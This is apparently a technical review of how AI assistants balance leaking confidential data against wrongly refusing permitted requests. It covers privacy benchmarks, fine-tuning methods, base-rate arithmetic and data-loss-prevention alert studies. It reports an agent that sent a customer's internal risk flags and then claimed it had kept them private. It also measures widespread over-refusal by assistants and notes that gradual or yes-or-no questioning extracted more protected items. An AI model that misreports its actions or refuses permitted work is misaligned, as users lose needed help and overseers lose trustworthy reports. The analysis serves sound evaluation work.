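GPT-5.4 has a d′ of about 4.0, and GLM-5.1 has a d′ of about 3.7. The assistant in the running example also has a d′ of about 3.7, which is therefore realistic for a strong 2026 model with a written policy but optimistic for the models in CI-Work. GLM-5.1 ranks first when both errors count equally, but GPT-5.4 would rank above it if one leaked item counted for more than about seven needed items withheld.

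Some models seem to refuse a whole message because part of it is forbidden. On average, models shared 75.6% of needed items when the outside party asked for everything at once and 84.2% when it asked gradually. Asking gradually also extracted more protected items, 22% compared with 10%, and a series of yes-or-no questions extracted the most, at 34%. The leading models' results barely changed from one approach to another.

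Error rates also varied by domain. On average across the models, assistants shared 91% of needed items in finance but only 48% in customer support, where Zheng and colleagues think the tasks are less clearly defined. Recruitment had the most leaks.

Text matching makes the scores reproducible, but it misses paraphrases. An assistant that described a salary as "just under the director's" would get credit for keeping it secret. The leak rates are therefore probably too low, and some needed items counted as missing may have been present in other words.

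### Do useful assistants leak more?

The two benchmark papers appear to disagree. Fu and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off in which greater usefulness often comes with more leaks. Zheng and colleagues argue that the trade-off is not fundamental, because GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and a few others did well on both measures. They also found that models with higher scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, kept more secrets, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation between GPQA Diamond scores and usefulness was slightly negative and could easily be zero.

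The most likely explanation is that CI-Work leaves its norms implicit, while POLAR-Bench states its policies. A more capable model is better at following both a written policy and the task. When no policy is written, the task is the only explicit instruction, so a model that follows instructions better will gather and pass on more information. Fu and colleagues similarly suggest that larger models get better at following explicit rules but not unstated ones.

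Assistants protected nearly as many items when the policy only described a category, such as contact information, as when it listed each field by name (79.8% versus 81.7%, averaged over all 22 models).

But the tests differ in other ways. They had no models in common, and the strongest models in POLAR-Bench are newer than those in CI-Work. CI-Work's agents had to find the material and compose a message, while POLAR-Bench's assistants were given the document and answered questions. CI-Work also used a language model as judge, which can catch paraphrases. A better test would give CI-Work's agents a written policy for each task and measure whether leakage fell without a loss of conveyance. The general privacy prompt did not test this, because it told GPT-5 to protect sensitive information without specifying what was sensitive.

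One result in POLAR-Bench suggests that some assistants could improve a lot. Zheng and colleagues added PrivacyChecker, a step that examines each flow of information before the assistant replies, to three of the weaker models. With this step, the share of items Ministral-3-3B protected rose from 48.3% to 75.8%, while the share of needed items it provided fell from 82.3% to 79.6%, a loss of about one percentage point for every ten gained. Apertus-70B improved on both measures, by less than six points each.

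### Agents that look safe because they do little

In June 2026, the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues. This joint test covered 12 routine tasks with no attacker, such as preparing for a new employee, handling a refund and writing a public help page. Each institute built its own version of the tasks and ran three models ten times on each task. They identify the models only as A, B and C, so readers can't tell how current the results are.

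Each task had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria. Some measured correctness, such as whether the meeting was on the right date. Others measured safety, such as whether an email to the other company left out an internal note about suing it. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, agents met 74% to 94% of the correctness criteria and 80% to 100% of the safety criteria, but they met every criterion in only 15% to 58% of runs. Many runs had only one or two failures, but a single failure can be a serious leak, such as telling the other company about the plan to sue it.

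Models sometimes completed a task correctly but not safely. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a delayed laptop and wanted to know the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's runs, models A and C met all the correctness criteria every time, but none of their runs was fully safe. Model B met slightly fewer correctness criteria and was safe every time.

Conversely, an agent may never reach the point where it could leak. In an example from Baek and colleagues, an agent had to summarise a list of software issues and remove sensitive data. It read only the titles, and the sensitive data was in the text below them. The language model that graded the run called this an "effective protective measure". A human reviewer thought the safety criterion should not apply, because the agent had never handled the sensitive data.

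The institutes marked a safety criterion "not applicable" if the agent had not taken the step that the criterion depended on, and left it out of the safety score. In Korea's runs of its own six tasks, 67 of model C's 350 safety criteria were not applicable. The model met 80.2% of the rest. Counting the 67 as safe would have raised its score to 84.0%. In 10 of model C's 60 runs, no safety criterion applied.

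This goes further than Goel and Gurevych, who left out refused tasks, because an agent can attempt a task without ever handling the forbidden material. The test does not give an over-refusal rate because it counts refusals as correctness failures, along with wrong dates, missing attachments and other mistakes.

An agent's own report can miss a leak, so its messages need to be checked. In the refund task, one agent noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags. It then sent the customer a message listing them, including a risk level of "critical", and afterwards reported that it had kept them private.

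The setup also affected the results. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, model B was fully correct and safe in 58% of Singapore's runs and 35% of Korea's. The two countries ran the same model on the same tasks, but with different tools and a different simulated user. A firm that connects a model to its own systems should expect a similar shift from any published figure.

### Training on explicit access rules

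Training can change how cautious a model is without making it better at judging what to withhold. It is clearly worthwhile only if it lowers one error rate without raising the other by as much, so a study has to report both leaks and over-refusals to show that training helped.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and Mistral-7B (2023), on a collection of databases called Spider. Each training example gave the model the asker's role, that role's permissions and a question about a database. The correct output was a database query if the role could see every table and column involved, and "Access Denied" if not. About half the examples called for a refusal. The paper then tested the models on new combinations of role and database from Spider and on a second collection, BIRD, which has longer and more detailed policies.

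They compared the fine-tuned models with prompting alone and with a two-step arrangement in which GPT-4o-mini (2024) checked each query against the policy. Their tables give the precision and recall of refusals. If half of the test requests were forbidden, the figures for Mistral-7B work out like this:

| Method | Spider: leaks | Spider: over-refusals | Spider: d′ | BIRD: leaks | BIRD: over-refusals | BIRD: d′ |
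|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 44% | 31% | 0.6 | 39% | 61% | 0.0 |
| Separate checker | 16% | 8% | 2.4 | 13% | 26% | 1.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 7% | 6% | 3.0 | 19% | 63% | 0.5 |

On Spider, fine-tuning greatly reduced both errors, so the model had learned to tell permitted questions from forbidden ones. On BIRD, it lost most of that ability. Fine-tuning halved leaks compared with prompting, but the model still refused most permitted questions, and the separate checker did much better. A model fine-tuned on one department's access rules may therefore not apply another's correctly.

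The leak and over-refusal columns above may be swapped. For one two-step system on long policies, an appendix lists a recall of 97.4%, which should mean that only 2.6% of forbidden requests got through, but the same row lists leakage of 33%. If the precision and recall figures actually describe permissions, the two columns should change places. The d′ values and the gap between Spider and BIRD would stay the same.

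Fine-tuning also raised the share of Mistral-7B's queries that ran and returned the right result, from 9% to 76% on Spider and from 8% to 34% on BIRD.

*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write out, before it answers, which permission the request needs, which permissions the user has and whether they match. The training examples include users with the right permission, users with the wrong one and members of the public with none. All three models tested, Qwen3-1.7B (2025), Llama-3.1-8B (2024) and Mistral-7B (2024), learned to refuse almost every unauthorised request. On a set of questions about hazardous subjects, they answered users with the wrong permission at most 0.14% of the time. The one weak result was that Qwen3-1.7B answered 6.5% of questions from the public.

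For permitted requests, Li and colleagues mainly report accuracy, compared with the same models after ordinary fine-tuning without access rules. Across five datasets and three models, accuracy ranged from 1.5 points higher to 10.3 points lower, and it was lower in 13 of the 15 cases. A drop in accuracy can come from wrong refusals or wrong answers. The only direct evidence on over-refusals comes from an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B. The model refused none of the permitted questions when its written reasoning was unaltered, but refused all of them when the researchers inserted a false statement at any step, such as the wrong permission for the user.

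That experiment suggests that the model relies on the written steps. It also means one mislabelled document could cause a run of wrong refusals. The task is simpler than the ones in CI-Work, because the user, documents and tools all come with permission labels, and the model mostly has to match them.

### Training on context

Matching labels doesn't help with a case like the payroll officer who looks up a neighbour's salary out of curiosity. For decisions that depend on purpose, Lan's method of reinforcement learning scores each reply as

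share of permitted items included − share of forbidden items included.

A reply that includes everything scores zero, and so does an empty one. To score well, the model has to separate the items it should share from those it should withhold. Averaged over many replies, the score equals the correct-refusal rate minus the over-refusal rate, counted by item. In CI-Work, the general privacy prompt would have lowered GPT-5's score from 0.82 to 0.72. The reward in *Loyal Agents* can rise because the model tells the two kinds of item apart better or because it becomes more or less cautious, and the total alone doesn't show which.

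Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, reports that improper disclosure fell in every model tested. *It Takes Two* (2026) presents a rival method, SELFCI, and reports less favourable results from a rerun of Lan's method. The tests used seven small open models released in 2024 and 2025. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of replies that disclosed something forbidden, and the second is the share that omitted something needed.

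| Model | Before training | Lan's method | SELFCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65% / 32% | 26% / 39% | 16% / 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35% / 47% | 17% / 22% | 18% / 19% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 38% / 44% | 35% / 41% | 9% / 43% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 42% / 34% | 31% / 37% | 15% / 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61% / 44% | 21% / 37% | 28% / 32% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 56% / 32% | 42% / 41% | 22% / 41% |
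| Qwen3-4B | 67% / 25% | 59% / 32% | 18% / 31% |

Both methods reduced leaks in all seven models, and both reduced omissions in the same three. Llama-3.1-8B improved most clearly: either method cut its omissions by more than half and its leaks by about half. Training increased omissions in the other four models, but in most of them leaks fell by much more, so those models learned more than just to be more cautious.

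Qwen3-4B is an exception under Lan's method. Its leaks fell by 8 points but its omissions rose by 8, so it apparently just became more cautious. The share of replies with neither error barely changed, from 26.0% to 26.9%, but reached 57.3% with SELFCI. The comparison comes from SELFCI's developers, who had more reason to optimize their own method than Lan's.

SELFCI starts from the same synthetic examples, which label each item as permitted or forbidden. The model first writes an explanation of why each permitted item is needed and why each forbidden one is inappropriate. Two copies of the model then act as teachers. One sees the explanations for sharing, and the other sees the explanations for withholding. The model in training sees neither and has to match both teachers' probabilities for each next word. It does this by minimising

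λ × (distance from the sharing teacher) + (1 − λ) × (distance from the withholding teacher),

where λ is between 0 and 1 and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The best compromise strongly favours words that both teachers find likely. The method therefore gives the model guidance at every word, while Lan's gives it one score for the whole reply.

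When the teachers saw only lists of permitted and forbidden items, 45% of Qwen3-4B's replies left out something needed, compared with 31% when the teachers saw explanations. Leaks were also slightly more common with lists alone. This fits the view that the model needs to learn why an item belongs in a reply, and that a list of secrets mainly teaches it to say less.

The gains were smaller on unfamiliar tasks. On PrivacyLens, a separate benchmark of what agents send or do at the end of a task, SELFCI reduced leakage from 41% to 32% for Qwen3-4B, with helpfulness almost unchanged at 1.9 out of 3, and from 57% to 47% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. SELFCI did better in another test, which gradually adds personal facts to the assistant's memory. Without either training method, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had inappropriately disclosed about 26% of the facts at least once after 48 tasks, compared with 21% with Lan's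 method and less than 5% with SELFCI.

SELFCI, Chain-of-Authorization and the database study fine-tuned only models from 2025 or earlier, with at most about eight billion parameters. The strongest models in POLAR-Bench already leak less than 1% with a written policy, so training has less room to reduce their leaks on that kind of task. They still fail to share 10% to 17% of needed items, and most offices would benefit more from training that reduced those omissions without adding leaks than from training that made the models more cautious.

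SELFCI's λ offers some control over the balance between leaks and omissions. At 0 the model protects more and omits more, and at 1 it does the opposite. The developers chose 0.5 as the best compromise. Because λ is fixed during training, an organisation that later wants a different balance has to train the model again.

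## Why can most refusals be wrong even when the assistant is accurate?

The precision of refusals, which is the share of refusals that are correct, depends on the base rate of forbidden requests as well as on the assistant's leak and over-refusal rates. If forbidden requests are rare, even a small over-refusal rate can produce far more wrong refusals than there are forbidden requests.

### One day's refusals

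On an average day, the middle setting refuses 9.5 of the firm's 10 forbidden requests and about 200 of its 9,990 permitted ones, so only 9.5 of roughly 209 refusals are correct.

| Setting | Correct refusals a day | Wrong refusals a day | Precision of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| Middle | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| Strict | 9.9 | 999 | 1.0% |

The middle setting still makes the right decision on 98% of requests, because nearly all of them are permitted and it answers nearly all of those. An assistant that never refused would be right on 99.9% of requests and would leak all the confidential information it was asked for, so overall accuracy is close to useless here.

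An assistant that catches 95% of forbidden requests is not necessarily correct in 95% of its refusals. Confusing these two rates is called the base-rate fallacy.

### Bayes' rule

The same calculation works for any base rate. Write b for the base rate, c for the correct-refusal rate and o for the over-refusal rate. Bayes' rule then gives

precision = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × o).

The numerator is the share of all requests that are forbidden and refused, and the denominator is the share refused for any reason. At the middle setting, the fraction is 0.00095 / 0.02093, so 4.5% of refused requests are forbidden ones.

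To find the over-refusal rate that a given precision requires, the formula can be turned round. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out this version, which Chouldechova published in 2017:

o = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × c.

For half of refusals to be correct, the second fraction must equal 1. If the assistant refuses 95% of the requests it should refuse, o must then be 0.95 / 999, or about 0.095%. The firm would have to cut its wrong refusals from 200 a day to about 9.5 without allowing more leaks.

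Reducing over-refusals raises precision, the share of refusals that are correct, much more than catching more forbidden requests does. At the middle setting, halving the over-refusal rate would raise precision from 4.5% to 8.7%, while catching all 10 forbidden requests instead of 9.5 would raise it only to 4.8%.

### The argument from intrusion detection

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, one security officer and 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 records in a million would be intrusive, a base rate of 1 in 50,000.

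Suppose the software flags all 20 of those records and only 1 in 100,000 of the harmless ones. It then raises about 10 false alarms, so two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If it catches only 70% of the intrusive records, 58% of its alarms are correct. But if it flags 1 in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms are correct, even if it catches every intrusive record. Axelsson expected the officer would soon learn to ignore every alarm. He also doubted that any detector could flag as few as 1 in 100,000 harmless records while still catching at least half of the intrusions.

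He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than to recognise intrusions, is what limits intrusion detection. The 2000 journal version, which Beznosov (2012) excerpts in *Intrusion Detection* for a university course, adds the practical rule that false alarms should be compared with the number of intrusions expected, not with the number of false alarms possible. By that rule, the middle setting's 2% over-refusal rate becomes 20 wrong refusals for every forbidden request received, which describes much better what the staff will experience.

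Axelsson called his base probabilities subjective, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. Ten times as many intrusions would raise the 2% only to about 17%.

Part of the argument applies less well to assistants, because an alarm protects nothing if the officer ignores it, whereas a refusal takes effect whether or not anyone believes it. Low precision therefore doesn't stop an assistant from keeping secrets, but it harms the people the assistant wrongly turns away.

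Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, returned to the problem two decades later and calculated how many analysts the false alarms would require. He took a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, a figure from 2011. That is about 120 million packets (the small units in which data travels) an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of them would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alerts an hour, the site would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift.

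Nobody would run a detector that way, and the calculation treats every packet as a separate alarm. Erbacher accepts that the problem is smaller when software analyses whole sessions, and suggests removing duplicate alerts before anyone sees them. His point about test data is more useful for assistants. One dataset he cites is 40% attacks. A detector that caught 95% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.37% of harmless items would have 99% precision on such data, but about 0.5% at Axelsson's base rate.

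### Re-weighting a benchmark

Tests of confidentiality have the same problem, because their designers usually include about as many forbidden cases as permitted ones. This balance lets them measure both error rates with few examples, but the resulting precision doesn't apply to an office where forbidden requests are rare. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) found the base-rate fallacy in 3 of 30 papers from leading security conferences. They recommend precision for rare events, but warn that it misleads when the test data contain too many of them.

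A firm can correct for this by putting the benchmark's two error rates into Bayes' rule with its own base rate. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example. It tested ten models on 135 pairs of scenarios in a fictional consulting firm. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to a colleague. The agent should do so if the memo comes from a verified colleague and refuse if it comes from an unverified outsider. Because each pair has one permitted and one forbidden case, exactly half of the cases are forbidden.

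When the models could see who had written each document and what the user was allowed to do, they refused 86% of unauthorised requests on average and failed to carry out 37% of authorised ones. If every such failure counts as a refusal, 70% of refusals on the benchmark are correct. If only 1 request in 1,000 is unauthorised, that share falls to 0.2%. At 10,000 requests a day, that means roughly 9 correct refusals and 3,700 wrong ones.

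That figure is too pessimistic, partly because some failures weren't refusals. About 15% of the failures happened when the agent ran out of turns. In about a third, the model objected that the material was sensitive or that authorisation was missing. Counting only that third gives an over-refusal rate of about 12% and a precision of 0.7%.

The permitted cases are also unusually hard, since each differs from a forbidden one in a single detail. Re-weighting corrects the mix of requests but not their difficulty. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) recommends measuring the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, or adjusting it to match, when testing defences against callers who impersonate someone with AI-generated video or audio. A firm can do the same for its assistant by running it on a sample of the firm's own routine requests.

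The definitions behind published error rates need checking before the rates are re-weighted for a different share of forbidden requests. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) uses "false positive" for access wrongly granted, which is a leak. One of its small classifiers has a false-positive rate of 18.9% and a false-negative rate of 4.7% on a test set adapted from existing instructions. If 1 request in 1,000 is forbidden, these rates give a precision of 1.7%, meaning that 1.7% of refusals are correct. Swapping the two rates would give 0.5%. The classifier's reported accuracy of 90.0% is a poor starting point because it doesn't fit the stated half-and-half mix of permitted and forbidden requests, which would give 88.2%.

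In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, the fine-tuned Mistral-7B had a refusal precision of 93.6% on Spider. Assuming half of those test requests were forbidden, the same model's precision would fall to about 1.4% in the running example.

Re-weighting can also change which model looks best. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can tell from an AI agent's early, innocent-looking steps that it is heading for an unethical act. On the benchmark's paired cases, Gemma3-27B scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall (0.84 against 0.82). The paper then re-weights the results as if 8% of cases were unethical, a rate taken from studies of malicious queries to chatbots. Gemma's precision becomes 35%, while GPT-5.4's is 100% because it raised no false alarms. Gemma still missed fewer unethical cases (14% against 31%), so the better choice depends on how harmful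 each kind of error is. A benchmark of 1,000 cases is also too small to show that GPT-5.4's false-alarm rate is below 0.095%.

### Low precision is not proof of a bad threshold

At the middle setting, the assistant wrongly refuses about 21 requests for each one it correctly refuses. That may be acceptable if the secret is a planned merger and a wrongly refused user can get the answer from a colleague in two minutes, but it would be absurd if the secret were the office holiday calendar. The firm can calculate this ratio from the precision, but to decide whether it is acceptable, it must also estimate how much more harm a leak does than a wrong refusal.

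High precision also doesn't show that an assistant protects confidential information. An assistant whose only refusal each day was the most blatant of ten forbidden requests would have a precision of 100% and a leak rate of 90%.

Precision can even fall because staff make fewer forbidden requests. If they learn the rules and make 5 a day instead of 10, precision at the middle setting drops from 4.5% to 2.3%, although the assistant hasn't changed and leaks have halved. A firm that tracks precision over time should therefore also track the two error rates.

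### Different base rates within one firm

A single base rate for the whole firm can hide large differences. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 daily requests concern pay, and that these include 8 of the 10 forbidden ones. If the middle setting's error rates are the same for every topic, its results look like this:

| Topic | Forbidden | Permitted | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
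| Pay | 8 | 492 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 44% |
| Everything else | 2 | 9,498 | 1.9 | 190 | 1% |

If the firm used the middle setting for requests about pay and let the assistant answer everything else, it would catch 7.6 of the 10 forbidden requests, with about 10 wrong refusals a day instead of 200. Applying the lenient setting to all requests would catch 8 but cause 20 wrong refusals. Ho and colleagues similarly suggest limiting checks to high-value decisions, which raises the base rate among the cases checked. The drawback is that the assistant would always answer the other two forbidden requests, which might be the ones about the merger.

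The frequency of each kind of request also matters when counting leaks. For each category of harmful request, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the share that a model answers by how common the category is in real chat logs. A firm could do the same with its own logs, since a 1% leak rate on a common kind of forbidden request can cause more leaks than a 20% rate on a rare one.

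Chouldechova's formula shows that an imperfect assistant can't have the same leak rate, over-refusal rate and precision in two departments with different base rates, which raises a question of fairness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a score that means the same probability in two groups. At any shared threshold, the group with the higher base rate has more false positives among its innocent members. A payroll officer with a proper reason to ask could therefore face more refusals because colleagues in the same department have misused their access. Setting thresholds by type of data avoids some of this, because the same threshold then applies to everyone who asks about pay.

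### When nobody knows the base rate

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and few firms could replace it with a measurement, because their records usually count only the cases that someone caught. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, for example, reports that a large medical centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees for opening patient records without permission between January and July 2018. That count can't be turned into a base rate without the total number of times staff opened records, and it leaves out anyone the system missed.

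The assistant's own refusals are a poor guide as well. In principle, a standard correction recovers the base rate from the share of requests refused:

base rate = (share refused − o) / (c − o).

The middle setting refuses 2.093% of requests, so the formula gives (2.093 − 2) / (95 − 2), or 0.1%, as it should. But if the firm had measured its over-refusal rate as 1.9% instead of 2%, the estimate would double to 0.2%. A measurement of 2.1% would make it negative. A weak checker causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that reviewed conversations between customers and an automated agent. It caught only about a fifth of the faults, so when it reported almost none, that was little evidence of how many there were.

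Having people label a random sample of requests is better, but they have the same problem. A reviewer who mistakes 1% of permitted requests for forbidden ones will mislabel about 100 of a day's 10,000 requests, when only about 10 really are forbidden. A second reviewer should therefore check every request that the first marks as forbidden.

Until a firm has a good estimate of the base rate, it can calculate precision for a range of values, as Ho and colleagues recommend. The last column below assumes 95% correct refusals.

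| Forbidden requests | Precision, lenient | Precision, middle | Precision, strict | Over-refusal rate needed for half of refusals to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 32% | 9% | 0.96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 29% | 4.5% | 1.0% | 0.095% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0095% |

Even when only 1 request in 100 is forbidden, most refusals at the lenient setting are correct. At the middle and strict settings, most refusals are wrong at all three base rates. When 1 request in 10,000 is forbidden, the firm receives one forbidden request a day, and even the lenient setting wrongly refuses 25 people for each correct refusal.

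## What do data-loss-prevention tools show about false positives?

Many firms use data-loss-prevention (DLP) tools to find a few improper disclosures in a large volume of ordinary traffic. The tools inspect emails, uploads and files, and log, warn about or block those that seem to contain confidential data. Like an assistant, they can miss leaks or flag harmless content. Reviewers have investigated many of their alerts, which gives some evidence of how often the alerts are correct.

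### How the software decides

Many DLP rules look for a pattern. When the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), began screening outgoing messages in 2015, it started with Social Security numbers, which have nine digits. TIGTA's *The First Phase of the Data Loss Prevention Solution Is Working* (2019), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, reports that extended American zip codes could trigger the rule because they also have nine digits. The IRS's rules also looked for keywords such as "SSN", and the agency excluded data that had caused false alarms.

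Faiz, Arshad and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting likelihood of legitimate data loss in email DLP*, describe other methods:

- Fingerprinting compares a file with parts of known confidential documents. It can catch a paragraph copied from a merger agreement, but probably not a summary of it.
- Tagging relies on labels attached to sensitive items, so it fails if someone has applied the wrong label or none.
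- Classifiers learn from examples of sensitive and harmless documents, and can therefore judge documents they have not seen before.
- Context rules consider where the data comes from, where it is going and how much of it there is.

Even a simple pattern rule can have a threshold. By default, many built-in patterns in Cisco's software need only one match in a file to trigger. Cisco's *Best Practices for the Data Loss Protection Policy* recommends requiring more matches, such as ten, to reduce false positives. A threshold of ten might suit a firm worried about losing a customer list, but it would let a single colleague's salary through.

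Some false alarms occur even when the tool correctly identifies confidential data. *DLP False Positives* (2026), a guide from the DLP vendor Cyberhaven, gives the example of a human-resources department that sends a payroll file to an outside processor. The file is confidential, but the processor is supposed to have it. A better salary detector would flag this file more reliably. To let it through, the rule has to consider the recipient and the purpose, as contextual integrity requires.

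### Logging, warning and blocking

The IRS's data-loss-prevention system responds differently in different places. TIGTA's *Actions Need to Be Taken to Improve the Data Loss Prevention Solution* (2024) gives the number of incidents for each part of the system.

| Part of the system | Response | Incidents in 2022 | Incidents in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in motion | Blocks outgoing messages with unprotected sensitive data | 88,254 | 95,491 |
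| Data in use | Warns users who are about to transfer such data | 139,678 | 158,077 |
| Data at rest | Scans stored files | 122,211 | 191,166 |

When the system blocks an email, the sender receives an explanation and a person reviews the message. The counts don't separate real incidents from false alarms, so they don't show how accurate the system is. The auditors also tried to send mock taxpayer data out of the agency. The system stopped only some of it, and they recommended more restrictive rules.

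Logging possible violations without blocking them avoids interrupting people's work, but it offers little protection if the logs go unread. At the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, DLP software flagged more than 600,000 potential violations between September 2015 and February 2016. According to American Banker's *FDIC Could Have Avoided Data Breaches, IG Says*, the agency had assigned one person to review them. That is about 4,800 per working day, or one every six seconds of an eight-hour day. The reviewer did not check most of the alerts about removable media, such as memory sticks.

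### Three months of email alerts

The best count of real and false alerts comes from Faiz and colleagues, who obtained 8,117 email alerts, involving 1,419 users, from a large British telecommunications company. The company's DLP system had raised them over three months from September 2018. The company's reviewers judged that 852 were real data losses and 7,265 were not. The precision was 10.5%, with between eight and nine false alerts for each real one. In the running example, the precision of refusals is 4.5% at the middle setting and 29% at the lenient one.

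The share of the company's alerts that were real could be lower than 10.5%, because the company may have already set aside its obvious false positives. Faiz and colleagues excluded alerts with the status "new", "triaged" or "false positive" from training because they had no final verdict, but they give 8,117 as the size of both the original dataset and the one with verdicts. The data are also partly synthetic, to protect the company's confidentiality.

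These counts aren't enough to calculate a false-positive rate, which also requires the number of harmless emails the system checked. If each of the 1,419 users sent 20 emails on each of 65 working days, the total would be about 1.8 million emails, and 7,265 false alarms would be a false-positive rate of about 0.4%. Including emails from employees who never triggered an alert would lower the rate further. As in the running example, a system can have both low precision and a low false-positive rate. The leak rate is also unknown, since nobody reviewed the emails that raised no alert.

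Faiz and colleagues do cite one study with a measured false-positive rate. Costante and colleagues built a monitor that learns normal database use and flags departures from it. On a dataset of about 12 million records, it had a false-positive rate of 0.003%, or roughly 360 false alarms if nearly all the records were harmless. This rate is well below the 0.095% at which half of the refusals in the running example would be correct. But database use is probably much more repetitive than the questions staff ask an assistant, so a similar rate would be hard for an assistant to reach.

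An earlier system, by Carvalho and Cohen, looked for misaddressed emails by checking whether each recipient was unusual for the sender. It was 82% accurate on about 1,100 simulated leaks. Faiz and colleagues point out that it would raise false alarms about anyone the sender had never written to. An assistant that treated unfamiliar users as suspicious would raise similar false alarms about new employees.

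### A model for sorting the alerts

Faiz and colleagues then trained a model to predict which alerts were real, so that reviewers could look at those first. They used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs were facts such as which policy the email had triggered, whether it was a reply, who received it and how many earlier alerts the sender had caused. The only input taken from the message text was a count of matched keywords.

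The final version had a recall of 64.0% and a precision of 85.2% on test data. If it performed equally well on all 8,117 alerts, the results would be roughly as follows.

| | Model predicts a real loss | Model predicts no loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Real losses (852)** | 545 | 307 |
| **Harmless alerts (7,265)** | 95 | 7,170 |

Reviewers would have 640 alerts to check instead of 8,117, and most of the 640 would be real losses. But if they ignored the rest, they would miss 307 real losses, more than a third of the total. It is therefore much safer to use the model to prioritize alerts than to discard them.

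The abstract reports more flattering figures of about 95% accuracy and an "average true positive value of 90%". The second figure isn't recall, which was 64.0%. The 14.79% that the paper calls the false-positive rate for data loss is actually one minus the precision, and the table implies a false-positive rate of about 1.3%. A model that called every alert harmless would be 89.5% accurate, which is above the 85% minimum that Faiz and colleagues set for a satisfactory model, although it would fail their other criteria.

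An earlier version of the random forest also used the severity grade each alert had before anyone investigated it. Its recall of 84.7% and precision of 91.7% were both higher than the later version's. Faiz and colleagues rejected it partly because they feared severity was skewing the model. (The paper's text and summary table disagree about which version included severity; these figures are based on the text.) A firm with a trustworthy severity grade should probably use it, but the link between severity and real loss in this partly synthetic data may not hold elsewhere.

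The model also used each department's record of past incidents. This may help predict losses, but it makes a careful employee in a careless department more likely to come under suspicion.

### What the surveys count

DLP alerts appear to be right more often in surveys than in the telecommunications data, but DLP vendors paid for most of the surveys. Cyberhaven's *The DLP Disconnect* (2025) reports the company's own survey, in which 300 security leaders estimated that 51% of alerts were false on average. Another vendor, MIND (2025), released and apparently sponsored a survey by the research firm Enterprise Strategy Group (ESG), in which the corresponding figure among 100 American decision-makers was 47%.

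The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has run two larger surveys. The vendor Jazz sponsored *DLP in the AI Era* (2026), and Netskope sponsored *Nearly One Third of Organizations Are Struggling to Manage Cumbersome Data Loss* (2023). The questions differed, so the results aren't directly comparable.

| Survey | Sponsor | Responses | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, 2026 | Jazz | 433 | 54% were handling alerts that mostly proved false |
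| Cyberhaven, 2025 | Cyberhaven | 300 | 51% of alerts were false, on average |
| MIND, 2025 | Apparently MIND | 100 | 47% of alerts inspected within 24 hours were false |
| Cloud Security Alliance, 2023 | Netskope | 2,673 | 19% named too many false positives as a top challenge |

The 47% and 51% are the shares of alerts that were false, so they correspond to one minus precision. They are little help in estimating the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless messages that trigger an alert. Suppose two firms each check a million harmless messages, and half of each firm's alerts are false. If one firm gets 100 alerts and the other gets 10,000, their false-positive rates are 0.005% and 0.5%.

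The ESG figure also leaves out most alerts. In the same survey, 92% of alerts were either false or still waiting to be inspected after 24 hours. Staff had inspected the other 8% and found them to be real. If that 8% corresponds to the 53% of inspected alerts that were real, staff inspected only about 15% of all alerts within a day. They probably inspected the most serious-looking alerts first, so the share of false alerts among the rest could well be higher.

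The respondents gave estimates from memory and may have defined false positives differently. One manager might count a payroll file sent to the payroll processor, while another might call that a correct match that needed no action. The sponsors also sell products that they say will reduce false alarms. Cyberhaven asked people whether they agreed with statements about "our clunky DLP", which is not neutral wording. The Cloud Security Alliance's 2023 announcement says that sponsors have no added influence on the content of its research. TechTarget's *DLP in the GenAI Era* describes a separate ESG survey of 370 people, which also found that most had trouble with false alarms taking up their teams' time.

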